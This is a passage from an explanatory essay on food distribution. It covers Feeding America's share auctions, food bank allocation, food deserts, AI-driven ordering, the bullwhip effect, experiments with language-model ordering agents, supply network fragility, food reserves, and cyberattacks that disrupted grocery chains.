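Prendergast, an economist, was on the committee that designed the replacement. The committee wanted food banks to choose their own food, which requires some kind of price. Using real money would have put food banks in the poorest areas at a disadvantage, since they often have the fewest donors. So Feeding America created a currency called "shares", gave more of it to food banks with greater need, and began auctioning truckloads of food twice a day. In the two-town example, this would be like giving B's people enough money to bid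 against A's. Bids can go as low as minus 2,000 shares, so a food bank can earn shares by taking a load nobody wants. According to the American Economic Association, a food bank could get seven pounds of cheaper food, such as snacks, for the price of one pound of cereal or meat.

In *Choice by Design*, Altmann used bids from 26,617 auctions between 2014 and 2017 to work out how much each food bank valued different foods, then simulated what would have happened under the old queue. He estimated that the auctions were worth as much to food banks as a 32.7% increase in the amount of food, or enough to support another 35,100 people. On average, 88% of food banks were better off, and none was worse off by a statistically significant amount. About half of the gain came from offering the day's loads together, so that food banks could compare them before bidding.

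Altmann also simulated a rule that keeps transport costs low by offering each load only to the nearest food bank. This rule achieved only 20% of the value of the auctions. The result is some of the clearest evidence that a cheap delivery plan can be a bad way to distribute food. However, it comes from a model, and it measures what food banks would bid for, which is only a proxy for how well their clients eat.

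An auction cannot create food that nobody has donated. In November 2025, a government shutdown disrupted programs that supply baby formula, and a Missouri food bank tried to win a truckload of formula at auction. According to Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* (2025), a New York food bank won it with a bid of 40,000 shares, more than the Missouri food bank had in its account. The Missouri food bank got a truck of snacks for 3,000 shares.

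Each food bank then has to divide its stock among local charities. *Multi-Period Donation Allocation for Food Banks under Stochastic Capacity and Supply* (Orgut, Ivy and colleagues, 2026) studies a food bank that serves 34 counties in North Carolina. Under its definition of a perfectly fair division, a county with 5% of the region's food-insecure people gets 5% of the food. But pantries can store and hand out only so much, and the amount changes as refrigerators break and volunteers leave. If two counties each need 100 tonnes and their pantries can handle 80 and 30 tonnes, a strictly equal division can give each only 30, even though the first county could hand out another 50.

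The food bank also has to ship before it knows what the pantries can handle that week. Food it holds back costs h per pound to store, and food the counties cannot use costs c per pound in waste. Orgut and colleagues prove that the best plan for a single week is to keep shipping until the chance that the weakest county cannot handle its share reaches h/c, or until the food runs out. If waste costs twice as much as storage, the food bank should accept a 50% chance of sending that county more than it can handle.

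Calculating an exact plan for several weeks takes too long for a food bank with little computing equipment, so the researchers tested simpler rules in simulations based on donations of dry goods in 2018–19. A rule that planned each week on its own held back too much food and, in a typical case, had a total cost about four times that of the benchmark solution. A rule that also considered the donations expected the following week came within about 1% of the benchmark on average, but did less well when the cost of waste was very high.

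The objective in these simulations covers only storage and waste, with no separate penalty when a family receives nothing. The food bank had no records of how much food each county could handle, so Orgut and colleagues estimated it from past shipments. A county that received little food in 2018–19 would therefore appear to have little capacity, and under strict equality that low estimate could limit how much food every other county receives. They advise managers to increase capacity where it is lowest relative to need. In the example above, another 10 tonnes of capacity in the weaker county would let the food bank hand out 20 tonnes more.

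### Shops and delivery rounds that lose money

A shop has costs, such as rent, that do not depend on how much it sells. In the two-town example, town B brings in at most $4,000 a week. If its shop costs $5,000 a week to run, the most profitable plan is to close it and ship nothing there. A manager with a paper ledger would reach the same conclusion, so such closures do not depend on software.

The same reasoning applies to home delivery, which could replace the shop. If sending a van to a village costs $120 and the chain makes $8 on each order, it needs 15 orders per trip to break even. If a village places only 10, the chain will leave it out of the delivery area unless residents pay a higher fee or the chain accepts a loss.

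A store closure harms people less if they can easily shop elsewhere. *Food Deserts and the Causes of Nutritional Inequality* (Allcott, Diamond and colleagues, 2019) examines whether food deserts, areas where healthy food is scarce or expensive, explain why rich Americans buy healthier groceries than poor ones. The researchers combined the purchases of about 61,000 households a year with the dates and locations of 6,721 supermarket openings from 2004 to 2016. When a supermarket opened nearby, people shopped there but bought much the same food as before. The researchers conclude that unequal access to supermarkets explains at most 1.5% of the nutrition gap. Most people had already been traveling to a supermarket. Even households in zip codes without one bought 85% of their groceries at supermarkets.

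Allcott and colleagues then simulated giving the poorest quarter of households the same products and prices as the richest quarter. This closed about 10% of the gap. They attribute the other 90% to differences in demand. Education and nutrition knowledge statistically explain about a third of those differences.

These results are strong evidence that opening supermarkets will do little to improve the average American's diet. They are weaker evidence about food insecurity, because the study measures how healthy people's groceries are, not whether they have enough. Someone who spends two hours on buses to buy the same groceries as before would show no change in this measure. An average over thousands of households, many with cars, may also hide serious harm to a few who cannot travel.

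Newer research suggests that the harm is concentrated. University of Florida's *Dollar stores may increase food deserts in under-resourced US cities* (2025) summarizes a study of neighborhoods from 2006 to 2020. In most places, the opening of a dollar store, a discount shop that usually sells little fresh food, had a small effect on access to groceries. But in the 14% of urban neighborhoods that started with only one grocery store, access fell considerably, and it fell further with each additional dollar store. Losses were more likely in areas with high poverty and few cars. The study measures access to shops and not what people eat, so it does not contradict Allcott and colleagues, but it does identify where a closure is most likely to matter.

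After a Sun Fresh supermarket closed in the Kansas City area, a resident told The Beacon that more neighbors were relying on the community garden. Six miles away, a cooperative grocery was about to close after five years, which would make its area a food desert again. PRB's *When the Grocery Store Closed, a Town Lost More Than Food* describes a case study of a rural Pennsylvania township, in which researchers argue that grocery stores, like pharmacies and churches, also support residents' health through social ties. These sources don't show how many people went hungry.

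### Less waste and fewer donations

Better forecasts let a grocer buy less food that will go unsold. The Pacific Coast Collaborative's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Reduce Food Waste in Grocery Retail* (2022) describes trials of AI ordering at two large American chains between 2020 and 2022, one lasting 18 months and the other eight weeks. More than 1,300 stores took part, mainly in their fruit and vegetable departments. Food waste fell by an average of 14.8% per store, and staff spent less time on ordering and restocking. At stores using Shelf Engine, one of the two systems, sales rose by between 3% and 63% depending on the product, which suggests that waste did not fall simply because shelves were emptier.

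The case study calls for caution because the companies selling the systems helped produce it, and it does not name the chains or describe a comparison group of stores without AI. Shelf Engine also charges grocers only for items they sell and bears the cost of the rest, so it has its own strong incentive not to order too much. Even so, both chains extended the systems to more stores, and Devine reports in *Move over, ChatGPT. AI is coming for food waste, too* that the other vendor, Afresh, has since moved into meat and seafood.

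Shops give some of their unsold food to charities. The case study counts these donations as surplus food but gives no figures for how the trials affected them. In Britain, the charity FareShare, which passes surplus food on to community groups, said supermarket donations had dropped by about 200 tonnes a month in the summer of 2022, as demand was surging. According to the BBC's *Supermarket push to cut waste hits food bank donations*, FareShare's Barnsley depot was taking in 40 fewer pallets a month, and a church in Salford that relied on the charity had half as much food to give out as a few months earlier. FareShare said supermarkets had become more willing to sell misshapen vegetables and food close to its date, which they would previously have donated.

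Tesco, Sainsbury's, Morrisons, Asda and Waitrose all told the BBC that their donations were steady. FareShare could still have received less, because the supermarkets gave to many organizations and may have shifted food from FareShare to others. Sainsbury's accepted that cutting waste might leave it with less to donate. FareShare also blamed problems in food production and supply chains, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from efficiency, let alone from software.

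More recent evidence is about the quality of donations. The Independent Food Aid Network's *Used By* presents a survey that the campaign group Feedback carried out in autumn 2024. Of 53 respondents from food banks, pantries and similar groups, 91% had thrown away food donated by businesses, usually because it was damaged or inedible. One food bank could not store chilled food but had to take everything the supermarket offered, and estimated that it threw away half. The sample is small, and people with complaints were probably more likely to respond. The survey also can't show whether donations have grown or shrunk since 2022.

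According to the survey, food that a retailer donates does not count as waste in its public reports, even if the charity has to throw it away the same day. A manager trying to reduce reported waste therefore gets as much credit for giving away rotten bananas as for giving away good ones. If the donations that better ordering eliminates are mostly unusable food, charities lose very little.

If it eliminates good food, the national effect would be small, but the loss could be severe for a church that depends on one supplier. Orgut and colleagues use Feeding America's estimate that a person needs 3.6 pounds (1.6 kg) of food a day. By that measure, 200 tonnes a month would feed about 4,100 people. More than three million people used British food banks in 2023–24, according to *Used By*.

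Shoppers, including the many poor households that buy nearly all of their own food, could gain more in total, but only if grocers pass on their savings. The American trials reported higher profits but not whether prices fell. People who rely on charity because they have almost no money to spend would gain little from a small price cut and could lose a free meal.

Food charities can get food without relying on supermarket waste. FareShare told the BBC that it had no objection to shops wasting less, and it has looked for other donors, including a manufacturer of frozen chips. A supermarket could also set aside a fixed quantity of good food for charities each week, like the minimum delivery to town B. This would cost the supermarket more than giving away leftovers, but charities would know how much food to expect.

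## Low stocks and automatic ordering

Spare stock protects shoppers when a truck is late or demand jumps, but it costs the store money. Better forecasts usually lead stores with ordering software to hold less of it.

### How a store sets its safety stock

The textbook method is the newsvendor rule, named after a seller who has to buy the day's newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. Let c_u be the profit a store loses on each sale it misses and c_o the money it loses on each unit it fails to sell. One more unit earns c_u if demand turns out higher than the order Q, and costs c_o if it does not. The store should keep adding units until the two expected amounts are equal:

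c_u × P(demand > Q) = c_o × P(demand ≤ Q)

which rearranges to

P(demand ≤ Q) = c_u ÷ (c_u + c_o).

The right-hand side is the best probability of having enough stock. If forecast errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the order is

Q = μ + zσ

where μ is the forecast and z is the number of standard deviations that gives the target probability. The term zσ is the safety stock. When an order has to last several days, the store uses the mean and standard deviation of demand over the whole period, as in *Measuring and implementing the bullwhip effect under a generalized demand process* (2010).

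Suppose a store expects to sell 1,000 loaves before its next delivery, and loses $1.50 on each missed sale and $0.50 on each unsold loaf. Its target is 1.50 ÷ 2.00, or 75%, which makes z about 0.67. If the standard deviation of the forecast is 200 loaves, the safety stock is 135. If new software cuts the standard deviation to 100, the safety stock falls to 67.

On ordinary days this halves both missed sales and discarded loaves, though the store still sells out a quarter of the time because the target has not changed. It does worse than the old system when demand rises for a reason the software has no data on, such as another shop closing suddenly. If demand is 1,100 loaves, the old order would leave 35 on the shelf, while the new one would be 33 short. The table allows for ordinary forecast errors on top of the surge.

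| Unforeseen rise in demand | Chance of selling out, old forecast | Chance of selling out, new forecast | Average missed sales, old forecast | Average missed sales, new forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 30 | 15 |
| 100 loaves | 43% | 63% | 64 | 58 |
| 300 loaves | 80% | 99% | 188 | 233 |

With a surge of 100, the store with the better forecast sells out more often but misses slightly fewer sales on average, because the old forecasts were sometimes far too low even without a surge. With a surge of 300, it turns away more customers than it would have with the old forecasts. Better forecasting therefore protects shoppers from everyday errors but leaves them more exposed to large events that nobody predicted.

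The rule also depends on whose losses it counts. The $1.50 is the store's lost profit, which may be much less than the harm to a family with no other shop nearby. If the chain valued a missed sale at $4.50, the target would be 90% and the safety stock under the new forecast would be 128 loaves, almost as many as before. For fresh fish that earns $0.40 when sold and loses $0.60 when unsold, the target is only 40%. The store then orders less than it expects people to want and plans to sell out on most days.

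### Why orders swing more than sales

The bullwhip effect is the growth of order swings as they pass from shops to warehouses to producers. Forecasting can cause it even when the arithmetic is correct. Suppose a store forecasts daily demand from its average sales over the last p days and keeps a target stock that covers L days of demand. If it sells 10 more cartons of milk today than on the day that drops out of the average, the forecast rises by 10/p and the target by 10L/p. The store then orders 10 extra cartons to replace what it sold and 10L/p more to reach the higher target. With L = 2 and p = 4, that makes 15 extra cartons. When the busy day drops out of the average, the target falls and the store orders less than it sells.

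Each order thus equals (1 + L/p) times the latest day's sales, minus L/p times the sales of the day that has just dropped out. If sales on different days are independent, the variance of orders divided by the variance of sales is

(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

For L = 2 and p = 4 this ratio is 2.5. Averaging over 20 days instead of 4 reduces it to 1.22, while doubling L to 4 with p still at 4 raises it to 5. Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000) derived the formula as a lower bound in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*. The true ratio can be higher because a store that also re-estimates its forecast error keeps changing its safety stock, as *The impact of stochastic lead times on the bullwhip effect* (2017) explains. A warehouse that forecasts from the store's orders in the same way will amplify the swings again.

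Not every supply chain behaves like this. A store that knows the true mean and spread of demand never changes its target, so it orders exactly what it just sold. *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) notes that company-level data, which often combine many months, may show no bullwhip.

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) lists other causes, including price changes, batch ordering and rationing. Of these, rationing matters most in a food shortage. If a supplier fills only 80% of each order, a grocer who needs 100 cases has a reason to ask for 125. The supplier then sees orders rise just as it runs short and cannot tell how much of the increase reflects real demand. Farmers suffer more from these swings in orders than most producers do because they cannot store milk for a month or raise more hens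 in a week.

### Experiments with AI ordering agents

The largest known use of learned ordering is at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. *DeepStock* (2026) describes a program trained by trial and error. By October 2025, it handled restocking for every product the company sold directly to consumers. Its developers write that this kind of training has had mixed success in inventory control, so they built a standard target-stock rule into the program. The deployment shows that learned ordering can work on a large scale, but not what happens to the suppliers' orders.

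Most of the evidence on swings comes from the beer game, a classroom simulation in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each player sees only their own stock and orders, and deliveries take time. Long and colleagues replaced the players with language models and compared the results with those of more than 100 students. The best setup cut the cost of the whole chain by up to 80%. Even without help, the small model Qwen-3 4B had costs 77% below the students'.

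The same model was much less reliable than its average suggests. Over 30 games with identical demand, its cost averaged 1,585, but the worst game cost 2,847. The retailer's orders hardly varied from game to game, while the factory's varied widely, and the differences grew as each game went on. Orders swung even when customers bought exactly four units every week, so the agents were creating the swings themselves. Asking the model 100 times and using its most common answer did not help, which suggests that it lacked a sound ordering policy rather than just answering at random.

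Long and colleagues found two remedies. Limiting what each agent could spend cut the average cost by 22% and the worst cost by 45%. This is risky for food, since a cap low enough to stop panic buying may also stop a store from responding to a real surge in demand. Training one shared model on the experience of all four companies worked even better, bringing the average cost down to 952 and the worst to 1,353. Four separate models, each trained on its own company's costs, did worse than the untrained model.

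Long and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback about the whole chain. However, the best version of the shared model scored each order by the costs of the company that placed it, so sharing experience may matter more than sharing a cost target. Either way, the result is a concern for real food chains, where a grocer, a wholesaler and a dairy are usually separate businesses and each tunes its software to its own costs.

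Two experiments from November 2026 produced conflicting results on whether newer models amplify swings in demand. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested three small models in a similar game. The variance of the retailer's orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand, and the supplier's was 13 to 179 times. A conventional target-stock rule also amplified the variance, by 6 to 7 times at the retailer and 41 to 120 times at the supplier. Two of the models often ordered nothing for a while and then placed a large order, although the game gave them no reason to order in batches. Customer demand varied by only three units either way, so orders that jumped between 0 and 24 produced very large ratios. Even so, the agents filled at least 94% of customer demand in every game.

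Amar's main finding is that such tests can be very unreliable. When she repeated one model's games with the same demand, the supplier's ratio in one game rose from 8 to 134. Because there were only three demand sequences, the results are weak evidence about any particular model.

The second experiment, in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026), used larger models. In its supply chain, an importer buys from an overseas factory through a port and supplies a wholesaler, who supplies a retailer. In normal weather, at every company in the chain, all four models' orders varied less than customers' purchases. The researchers then warned the agents of a typhoon that had a 50% chance of closing the port for three days, and later revised the chance to 70% or 30%.

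Three of the four models overreacted when the updated forecast showed the storm heading for the port. They ordered 1.8 to 3.3 times the extra stock ordered by a rule that covers the expected shortage. Their retailers and wholesalers also stocked up, although the port did not supply them directly. The table shows average costs over ten demand sequences.

| Who places the orders | Cost with the port open and no warning | Added by a closure without warning | Average change caused by the warning |
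|---|---|---|---|
| Target-stock rule that covers half the expected shortage | 593 | +55 | −8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | +47 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | +37 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | +15 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | +14 | +169 |

The effects of the warning on the two GPT models could be due to chance, but the Claude chains had higher costs with the warning in all ten sequences. In the worst case, the Sonnet wholesaler drained the importer's stock and kept ordering while the port was closed, and the importer's unfilled orders tripled. Joo and colleagues link this to giving too little weight to goods already on their way, a mistake people also make in the beer game.

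The experiments suggest that capable models can keep orders steady in normal conditions, but most still respond badly to news of a possible shortage, which would matter most to people who run food supply chains. The tests all used simple supply chains with a single product. Joo and colleagues also ran their models with little reasoning before each decision, so a company that prepared its agents carefully might do better.

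The typhoon experiment also included a lean chain, in which a target-stock rule kept a safety stock of only four units, or one day of demand, at each company below the factory. Over 1,000 demand sequences, a three-day closure raised that chain's cost by 19%, and backlogs reached as far as the retailer. When companies followed a rule that imitates human players, they held much more stock, and the closure raised the chain's cost by only 2.5%. But this human-like chain cost more than twice as much as the lean one without a closure, and it was still far more expensive with one.

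Cost is a poor guide to how well people eat, though. In the game, a late unit costs twice as much per day as a stored one, and customers wait for it. When every company used the rule to stock up before a closure, the chain's total cost rose by 78, which Joo and colleagues count as a loss. Yet the retailer's backlog, the only part of the chain's backlog that customers notice, fell by 42%. For food, the more expensive plan might well have been better.

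### When every company keeps little stock

A store's safety stock also protects companies further along the chain. In *Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks*, Martin, Moran and colleagues (2026) model what happens when all companies keep little safety stock. Each company in the model makes one product from the products of several suppliers. It cannot replace a missing input with another, so its scarcest input limits its output, just as a bakery with flour but no yeast can't make ordinary bread.

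The network's behavior depends mainly on σ, the size of the random changes in each firm's productivity, and κ, the inventory buffer. (This σ is different from the forecast error above.) Each firm orders enough inputs for its next period of production plus κ further periods. When κ is zero, supply is purely just-in-time. Part of the stock spoils in every period.

In simulations, a critical line separates stable networks from those prone to collapse. Shortages stay local and total output varies around a steady level when buffers are large and shocks are small. With small buffers and large shocks, one firm's shortage reduces its customers' output, then their customers' output, until production stops everywhere. In a large network of this second kind, collapse is practically certain eventually, even though no disaster hits all the firms at once. A stable network's output becomes more erratic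 as the network gets closer to the line.

Martin and colleagues derive a formula for the line in an extreme case where stock spoils very quickly and each firm has many suppliers:

σ_c = ln b ÷ (2√(ln K))

Here K is the number of inputs each firm needs, and b is the stock that survives spoilage, as a multiple of the next period's needs. The network is stable if σ is below σ_c. This is because each firm depends on the worst-hit of its K suppliers, whose output in a typical period is multiplied by about e^(−2σ√(ln K)). The buffer can offset this by a factor of b. If the product of these two factors is less than one, the shortage grows every period.

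With six inputs and b = 2, the network can withstand shocks up to about 0.26. If firms cut the surviving stock to 1.5 times their needs, the limit drops to 0.15. The time to collapse is about σ_c ÷ (σ − σ_c) periods, so a network with shocks 10% above the limit lasts around 10 periods and one with shocks 1% above it lasts around 100. A fragile network can therefore run normally for a long time, and managers may conclude from its good record that their stocks are large enough.

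Martin and colleagues argue that competition pushes real networks toward the line. A firm that trims its buffer keeps all the savings on storage and interest, while its customers bear part of the cost of any shortage. Since every firm has the same incentive, buffers shrink across the network without anyone intending to make it fragile. Forecasting software would add to this pressure by giving each firm a sound reason to hold less stock. The model doesn't test this argument, because it assigns every firm the same fixed κ instead of letting firms choose their own.

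Firms can also protect themselves by changing suppliers. If a firm can choose each period among M suppliers of every input, the largest shock the network can withstand grows roughly with the square root of M. If each firm needs K inputs, the danger of collapse disappears once M exceeds ln K ÷ ln 2. For ten inputs this threshold is 3.3, so four possible suppliers of each would be enough. But firms must be able to switch much faster than the network collapses. If the network would fail in ten periods, a firm that takes eight to approve a new supplier gets little benefit. The result also assumes that suppliers fail independently, which is unlikely if they all depend on the same port, crop or warehouse.

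The model's biggest omission is prices. In a real shortage, the price of yeast would rise, some bakers would buy less, and producers would have a reason to make more or bring it from further away. Martin and colleagues reply that a higher price cannot create stock that does not exist, so physical shortages still matter in the short run. That is reasonable over days or weeks, but over months these responses to price make total collapse much less realistic. Higher prices can also keep a food network running by excluding people who cannot pay, as in the famines Sen studied, so a network that counts as resilient in the model could still leave people hungry.

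The model also treats all firms as alike and ignores credit. Real bakers can often change a recipe, and a chain with thousands of shops matters more than a corner store. The formula therefore should not be used to estimate how close any real food system is to failure. Some empirical evidence does support the general idea. Martin and colleagues cite a study in which French firms with low inventories or few alternative suppliers lost more output during the pandemic's supply disruptions.

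### Whether AI can replace stock

Christopher Tang, a professor emeritus of supply chain management at UCLA, believes companies will no longer have to choose between low costs and resilience. In Delve's *AI will make supply chains both lean and resilient*, he describes a two-level system. Some AI models would handle routine work such as scheduling and contracts. Another would act as a "control tower", monitoring this work for signs of trouble and advising managers on what to change. Tang thinks companies can no longer forecast large disruptions well enough to know which extra stock or suppliers to pay for, so they should become faster at responding.

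Tang offers no data, but the network model gives his argument some support. In that model, fast switching between suppliers can remove the danger even when stocks are low. If AI finds a new source of flour in an hour instead of a week, it partly replaces a week's stock. Better forecasts also free money that a company could spend on a second supplier, although it may prefer to keep the money.

Speed helps only if another supplier has food to spare and can deliver it in time. In the typhoon experiment, a small test of this, the warning came six days before the port closed, but orders took four days to arrive, so the importer had only two days to place orders that would arrive before the closure. Even the best rule that Joo and colleagues tried lowered the expected cost by only about 1%. If a region's mills or trucks are all busy, a faster search will mostly determine which company gets the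 supply, and a small grocer without such software could end up with less than before.

Resilience without extra stock is therefore most plausible for local problems, such as a fire at one bakery, where other suppliers have spare capacity, and least plausible when a disaster affects many suppliers at once. A chain could use AI to handle local problems and prepare for wider disasters by keeping larger stocks of a few basic foods, which would cost much less than holding more of everything.

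### Public food reserves

Companies have little reason to store food for a disaster that may come once in twenty years, because most of the benefit would go to other people. Some governments therefore arrange reserves. Switzerland requires private companies to keep stocks of staples such as grain, rice, sugar and cooking oil. In Finland, a state agency is responsible for emergency grain stocks. India's government buys wheat and rice from farmers and sells or gives much of it to poorer households through ration shops.

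The yearly cost of a reserve consists of storage, interest on the money tied up in the food, and losses from replacing old stock. For dry staples, this cost can be low. Suppose grain costs $250 a tonne, interest is 5%, and storage and replacement cost $25 a tonne each year. Holding a tonne then costs $37.50 a year. A three-month supply at 10 kg per person per month would cost about $1.10 per person per year, after an initial purchase of $7.50. Fresh milk and vegetables are harder to store, and even grain is of little use in an emergency without working mills, bakeries and trucks.

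Larger reserves do not always make a country's supply much safer. Zhu, Rulli and Zhou (2026), in *Import dependence and per capita production are main determinants*, simulated crop failures using 2023 data on wheat, rice, maize and soybeans in up to 169 economies. Public and private world stocks of these crops equaled about 22% of a year's production. In the simulation, a major producer loses a harvest equal to up to 1% of the world's output. It first draws on its own stocks, then consumes a little less, and finally exports less or imports more, which passes the shortage to its trading partners. A country using its reserves cannot increase its exports to help others.

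Countries that imported much of their food and grew little per person lost the most. Zhu and colleagues then increased stocks by 20% in the fifth of economies that depended most on imports, and gave a small reserve to any that had none. This helped only modestly overall. For wheat, many of the benefits went to other countries, probably because the importers competed less for what was left. For rice, the change left some economies, notably Canada, worse off. Moving imports toward stronger exporters also helped only modestly, and for maize and soybeans it sometimes did harm, perhaps because more countries then relied on the same few sellers.

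The small size of the policy explains at least part of this result. The model lets a country use only a fifth of its stocks against a shock, so a country with ten weeks of food could draw on two weeks' worth. A 20% increase in its stocks would raise that to 2.4 weeks. The study is good evidence that small additions to reserves will not protect an import-dependent country. It does not test a reserve of several months that the government is willing to use in full.

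Zhu and colleagues also measure each country's total supply, but not how that supply is divided among its people. Even a full reserve would not protect people who have lost their income unless the government also gave them free food or cash.

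## Few warehouses and shared software

A grocery chain can hold less stock, even without better forecasts, by keeping its food in fewer places. Software that minimizes cost therefore tends to favor a few large warehouses over many small ones. More shops then depend on each building and on the programs that run it.

### Four warehouses or one

Suppose a chain has four warehouses that each ship about 1,000 pallets of food a day. The error in each warehouse's forecast has a standard deviation of σ = 100 pallets. Each warehouse keeps a safety stock of 2σ, or 200 pallets, so the chain holds 800 spare pallets. Each warehouse's stock is enough on about 98% of days.

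If the chain moves everything into one building, the errors partly cancel, because customers in the north may buy more than expected on a day when customers in the south buy less. The variances of independent errors add, so the standard deviation of the total is √(4 × 100²) = 200 pallets, and the merged warehouse needs only 400 spare pallets for the same protection. In general, merging n equal warehouses divides the total safety stock by √n.

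The saving is smaller when regions tend to err in the same direction. If each pair of regions has a correlation of ρ, the merged warehouse needs a safety stock of

2σ√(n + n(n − 1)ρ).

With four regions and ρ = 0.5, the merged warehouse needs 632 spare pallets. With ρ = 1 it needs 800, and merging saves nothing. If a chain has cut its spare stock to 400 pallets because regional errors are normally independent, it has about a 16% chance of running short during a national rush to the shops, which raises demand in every region at once. With four warehouses holding 200 spare pallets each, the chance would still be 2%.

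On ordinary days, pooling stock in central warehouses helps both shoppers and the chain, since a pallet can go to whichever region runs low. The chain also pays for fewer buildings and machines, though its trucks have to drive further. *Just in Case* (Lang, Neumann and So, 2025), a study for Britain's National Preparedness Commission, notes that the same reasoning has led manufacturers to replace many plants with a few giant ones.

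The disadvantage of having few warehouses appears when one stops operating. In the table, each warehouse is assumed to be out of action on one day in 100. In the last column, all four warehouses run on the same software, and that software causes every stoppage.

| | Four warehouses, separate systems | One warehouse | Four warehouses, one shared system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety stock (pallets) | 800 | 400 | 800 |
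| Chance of some stoppage on a given day | 3.9% | 1% | 1% |
| Daily shipments lost in a typical stoppage | 1,000 of 4,000 | All 4,000 | All 4,000 |
| Chance of losing all shipments on a given day | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

The average loss is 40 pallets a day in every column, so a planner who looks only at averages sees no difference. But when one of four warehouses stops, the other three can work longer hours to make up part of the loss, which is impossible when everything stops. The reduction in safety stock matters much less, since the 400 pallets saved by the merger are only a tenth of one day's shipments.

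### Britain's 131 distribution centers

Using company and other websites, Lang and colleagues estimate that about 131 distribution centers supply some 12,284 British food shops. The rows of their table add up to 129 centers and 13,118 shops, and one row combines Sainsbury's with Argos, which mainly sells household goods. Tim Lang, an emeritus professor of food policy, was less cautious in the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2026), where he said that nine companies sell 94.5% of Britain's retail food and have "precisely 131" hubs. He compared the danger to the drone attacks in Ukraine.

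If each chain's centers share its work equally, no chain in the table has a center that handles more than about 1.5% of the country's groceries. Tesco, the largest chain, has 20 centers and 27.9% of grocery sales, or about 1.4% per center. Waitrose has only three centers and 4.6% of sales, or about 1.5% per center. A fire at one center could leave a third of Waitrose's shops short, or remove all the chilled food from a region, without much effect on national supply. But a fault that stopped Tesco's ordering software could affect more than a quarter of the country's groceries at once.

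According to the National Audit Office's *Resilience of the food supply chain to disruptions* (2026), the government's database of critical infrastructure contains no food supply assets, because the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) had judged that none was critical enough by itself. That judgment is defensible for individual warehouses, but it leaves out software that runs many of them. Defra began reconsidering its position in late 2025.

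Lang told the Lords that the system typically stores two or three days' worth of a product, sometimes four and sometimes almost none. Minette Batters, a former president of the National Farmers' Union, told the same hearing that England relies more on the big retailers' national network than Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland do. Lang told the House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee that food supply is "a software-based system" that people still tend to think of as farming (*Oral evidence*, 2026).

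Eagle (2026), a Defra minister, was more confident. In *Food Supply*, Eagle told Parliament in April that Britain's supply chain was well equipped for disruption because it drew on many sources, and that the government had no food stockpiles or current plans to create any. Karen Betts, head of the food manufacturers' trade association, told the Commons committee that the system was "incredibly resilient" because of its diversity, though she warned against complacency. Some large retailers were more receptive to Lang's criticism and told him they could store more.

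The National Audit Office, which checks government spending for Parliament, partly supports both sides. It found that overall food supply had held up in recent shocks because companies could switch suppliers and people could buy from other retailers. It also found that nobody has tested the system against a catastrophic failure, and that Defra is less confident about the next five to ten years. Having a range of suppliers and retailers protects shoppers only if they do not all fail together, and recent software failures give some evidence of when that happens.

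### When the software stopped

In 2021, a ransomware attack, in which criminals disable a company's systems and demand money, hit the meat company JBS. Its plants stopped work even though the animals, staff and buildings were available, according to Mohammed Alzuhair, a doctoral candidate at Durham University Business School. Some Australian farmers overrode the systems, he writes, but problems were widespread. The attack mainly reduced meat production rather than trapping finished meat in warehouses.

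Blue Yonder runs planning and warehouse software for other companies on its own servers. When ransomware disrupted those services in November 2024, it affected warehouse systems for fresh food at Morrisons and Sainsbury's, according to ASIS International's *Starbucks, Grocers Revert to Manual Processes After Ransomware Attack*. The two chains compete with each other and together sell about 24% of Britain's groceries. The food was still in the warehouses, but staff had lost their usual way of tracking it and sending it out. The MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics (2025) reports that Morrisons went back to manual processes.

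The same month, an attack on the Dutch company Ahold Delhaize affected Stop & Shop, the largest supermarket chain in New England. About a week later, WBUR's *Attention, Stop & Shop customers* (2024) reported bare produce shelves at a store near Boston, and the chain was still warning customers about shortages.

In Britain in 2025, a cyberattack on Marks & Spencer stopped customers from ordering on its website for more than six weeks and reduced the choice in its shops, according to Fortune (2025). Another attack emptied shelves at some branches of the Co-op, a chain with many small shops. Most people could buy their food elsewhere, but Lang told the Commons committee that in Orkney and Shetland, where the nearest alternative may be a ferry ride away, the Co-op attack had mattered more than the one on Marks & Spencer.

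In June 2025, a cyberattack disabled the ordering systems of United Natural Foods, a wholesaler that supplies Whole Foods and other American grocers, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Whole Foods' working to restock shelves as distributor faces cyberattack*. The company suspended its systems and paused deliveries to Whole Foods. Fortune's report includes a photograph of empty shelves at a New York Whole Foods on June 10, the day after the wholesaler disclosed the breach. Either deliveries had already been failing by then, or the store had very little in reserve.

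United Natural Foods gradually resumed taking orders and receiving goods, according to FreightWaves' *Whole Foods distributor remains hobbled following possible cyberattack*. SupplyChainBrain published *Cyberattack on Supplier Causes Empty Shelves at Whole Foods* on June 24, 2025, but this may be late coverage rather than a sign that the shortage lasted two weeks. A shopper could go to another supermarket, but a small grocer that bought most of its stock from United Natural Foods would have had to find a new supplier within days.

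Ahold Delhaize suffered a larger attack in October 2026. *Cyber incident hits grocery stores in US, Netherlands and Belgium* (Martin, 2026) reported that the disruption began on Sunday, October 11, and affected distribution centers, online orders and prices in shops. The company's Dutch supermarket chain, Albert Heijn, suspended home deliveries, and its electronic shelf labels showed outdated discounts. Ahold Delhaize had taken some systems offline to protect them, so its own precautions may have caused part of the disruption. A housebound Stop & Shop customer complained online of hearing nothing about a delivery due that Thursday.

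Stores stayed open throughout, and the company restored its online services in stages. American websites and apps were working again by October 21, according to Van Rompaey (2026), in *Ahold Delhaize's U.S. websites are also back online*. Albert Heijn's home deliveries returned last. They resumed on October 23, 12 days after the trouble began, according to Best (2026), in *Albert Heijn resumes online deliveries after cyber outage*.

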